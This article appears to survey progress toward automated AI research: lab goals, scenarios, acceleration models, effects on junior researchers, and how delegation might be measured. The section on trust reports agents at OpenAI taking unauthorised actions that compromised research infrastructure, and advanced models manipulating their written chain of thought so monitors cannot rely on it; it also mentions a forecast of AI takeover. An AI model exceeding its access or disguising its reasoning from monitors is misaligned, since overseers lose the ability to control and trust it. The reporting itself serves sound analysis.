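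### From research intern to automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. Its definition covers clearly specified tasks that a person assigns and directs, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system might qualify even if it completes such tasks only one time in three, or only with help. Help seems to be common. In OpenAI's figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. Human interns need supervision too, but the name could suggest more independence than the figures support.

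OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's report does not explain how the company will decide whether it has met this target.

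At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, task length would double four and a half times in the 18 months between the two dates, growing from three working days to about 68, or roughly three months. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would reach only about 18 working days. But an agent that can spend three months on a question may still need someone to choose the question, so longer tasks alone would not produce the researcher that Kahn describes.

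Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and compute don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. The researcher in the attention project would still choose the question and the window size, and occasionally correct the agent. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept rising so far.

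In the second scenario, agents do most of the development while people set directions and judge results. One researcher might oversee dozens of projects like the attention project and read only the final comparisons. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, although human review and other slow steps would limit the pace. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario.

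In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the speed of progress depends largely on the supply of compute. People would concentrate on oversight and verification. This is level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic is least certain what would happen to alignment in this scenario, since rare faults in one model could become more common as it builds the next.

METR's findings from November 2026 fit the second scenario, because AI still worked mainly as the researchers' assistant. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express.

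### Can agents learn to choose the problem?

Whether the third scenario happens depends partly on research taste. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic argues, agents could do a great deal without taste. Anthropic also suggests that they may acquire it, much as models became good at explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles after once failing at both. It treats its models' improvement at choosing next steps as an early sign.

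Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compares AI research to mathematics. He says models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions, in 88 hours. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research is similar because persistence can uncover many easy gains that people have missed.

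But a computer can check a formal proof step by step, and much of AI research can't be checked that way. Naam expects AI to surpass people in fields where a computer can generate unlimited training problems and check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. Finding out that a research question was a poor choice can take a year, and even then nobody knows what the rejected questions would have produced, so examples for training a model's taste are slow to collect. Companies whose agents run thousands of experiments will collect them faster than anyone has before, though mostly for ideas that a quick experiment can test.

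AI researchers disagree about how hard this will be. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The group included 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which agents would first speed up people's coding, then handle parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles.

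Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought that agents could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A professor, by contrast, expected AI to be able to do a doctoral student's work. He described model development as a vast search through possible settings, which a computer could carry out given enough processing power.

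Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new concepts could remove. One reason to trust the company researchers' view is that they work close to the newest models and have seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics reply that companies need to impress investors and that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to work for them. The study cannot settle who is right, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Coding agents have since improved about as fast as the optimists expected, but that is little evidence of how well agents can choose problems.

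The disagreement affects what researchers should learn now. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argued that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put all researchers out of work. He expects research jobs to change radically and advises people to build skills that complement AI, including taste and judgement. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Even then, Narayanan's advice would be sound if the agents needed direction, but it would serve researchers poorly in the long term if agents learned taste next.

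### Could AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Even if agents could do all of AI research, progress might not keep accelerating. Good ideas may become harder to find, or experiments may need more compute than companies have. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Progress affects future progress in two ways. Earlier discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and they also produce more capable models, which help with the research. The acceleration sustains itself if

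direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. The threshold is 1 because when efficiency is 1% higher, its yearly gain must also be 1% larger to keep the same growth rate.

Suppose that 1% more efficiency directly leads to 0.4% more improvement per year. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.8% more improvement. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows unless the company adds people or compute. If better agents raised the effect of capability on improvement from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself. These numbers are invented, but they show that agents can become more useful for years before growth switches from slowing down to speeding up.

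Cunningham and colleagues estimate from real data that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%. The feedback is too weak for now to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much more productive AI makes them, which may be too high.

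In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider reasons why an acceleration might fade, such as shortages of data or compute, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.7 times. The wide gap between these estimates shows how little the available data can establish. According to noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt an explosion, because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

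*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for further research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. This result is compatible with the estimate of 9%, because that estimate describes how much AI helps today, while the simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start.

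METR's November report led many forecasters to expect faster progress. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge it.

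In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Christiano calls for a pause. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting by treating 2027 as the expected date. Many of these forecasts moved in response to the same redacted report, so their moving together is weak evidence that they are right.

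### Who will train the next researchers?

Beginners in research usually start with small, well-defined tasks that agents are good at, such as fixing a bug, rerunning a baseline or plotting a result. Chan and colleagues cite reports that coding tools can already do some of the work expected of junior AI researchers. An Anthropic employee said they would be "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had brought back what Claude produced in a day or two.

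The effect on hiring is unclear. One participant in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to need fewer researchers. Chan and colleagues note that human labour could instead become more valuable before full automation, because people would still do the steps that limit the pace of research. The number of researchers might then stay high or grow. But those steps include setting the direction of research, so experienced people would probably benefit more than beginners. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published on their researchers' use of agents do not separate junior from senior staff, so they cannot show whether experienced researchers are benefiting more.

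Beginners may also find it harder to learn the work. Chan and colleagues warn that experienced researchers who delegate risk losing their detailed understanding of the code. A beginner who delegates from the first day may never develop that understanding. For example, someone who has never tracked down a bug that leaks future tokens to a model may be pleased with a suspiciously good score that would make an experienced researcher check the code.

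Agents let beginners see the results of many more experiments. If engineering became five times faster, a researcher who now tests 20 ideas a year could test 100, provided that enough chips were available. If research taste develops by predicting what will work and then finding out, the extra results could help a great deal. The benefit would be much smaller for someone who only reads the agent's summary. A supervisor could ask a beginner to write down a prediction before each run, write the most important function by hand, and look for a bug planted in an agent's code. These exercises would take up some of the time the agent saves, and their usefulness would need testing.

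Employers may have little reason to pay for this training if researchers often move to other companies. Training beginners is partly a precaution in case progress stalls, because AI research would then still need experienced people in ten years and may have too few of them. The shortage will matter much less if agents learn to choose problems and judge results.

Beginners could also lose contact with colleagues. The Anthropic employee who missed exchanging small favors at work said each favor had created "a little mutual awareness". A junior researcher who asks a colleague for help with a script may also learn that the dataset has a known fault, or that another team tried the same idea last year. An agent can fix the script, but it can pass on such information only if somebody has written it down. Senior researchers would lose a chance to notice what beginners don't understand.

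### Trust limits what people delegate

An agent that can do a task still needs permission and access. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI took unauthorised actions and compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some of it under stronger controls.

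In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The restriction moved research to other models more than it reduced it. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, while compute for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the compute before the restriction and that the total fell by only about 2%.

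Restrictions on what an agent can do also change the division of labour. An agent that cannot reach the internet or start a training run has to leave those steps to a person. A more capable agent can do more damage, so a company may give it less freedom than a weaker one.

Monitoring may become the tighter limit. Companies supervise agents partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate the text, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. He expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", Kahn reports. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common but also sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, which Kahn finds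 somewhat contradictory.

Other companies may slow down too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading developers to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed. A shared slowdown would give companies time to improve their monitoring before they hand over more work.

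Researchers outside the large companies may have to delegate to less capable agents. Seventeen of the 25 participants in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The most common reasons they gave were to keep an advantage over competitors and to save scarce compute for the company's own research. The productivity gains that METR reported at Anthropic already involve models the company has not released. A university group could therefore divide work between people and agents as a large company did a year earlier.

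### Which measurements would show a shift?

Usage figures show that people rely on agents more, but not which decisions people now leave to the agents. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of automation and its effects, several of which would show changes in the division of labour.

| Measurement | A sign that agents are taking over more | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on writing code and designing experiments, more on directing agents and reviewing their work | The company has changed its priorities |
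| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People adopt agents' recommendations on training runs or compute with little change | The agents recommend what people already wanted |
| Results of people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks | Agents alone do as well as mixed teams | The tasks have unusually clear goals |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer people produce the same amount of research | Funding has fallen |
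| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Agents may start large runs or change shared code by themselves | The company has lowered its standards |
| Defects in agents' work, by level of human review | Defects remain rare as people review less | Nobody is finding the defects |

Combining measurements helps rule out some of these explanations. If agents took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work became more common, the company would probably be delegating faster than its agents' reliability justified. If defects stayed rare even in random samples that experts checked closely, the wider use of agents would be easier to defend.

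Data on how researchers spend their time would show most directly whether they are moving from writing to judging. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies the activity on a researcher's screen. Such software would raise privacy concerns and miss any thinking done away from the computer. It also couldn't show who is in charge, because two researchers might both spend the day reviewing results even though one chose the projects and the other only approved an agent's choices. A record of who proposed each project, and how often people rejected or changed proposals, would show the difference.

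Companies may be reluctant to publish such records, which reveal their strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive measurements to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others want some reporting to be compulsory, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). These reports would include the share of research done by AI, the pace of progress, how research spending is divided, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors inside the companies, who could check whether a person made a decision or only signed off on it.
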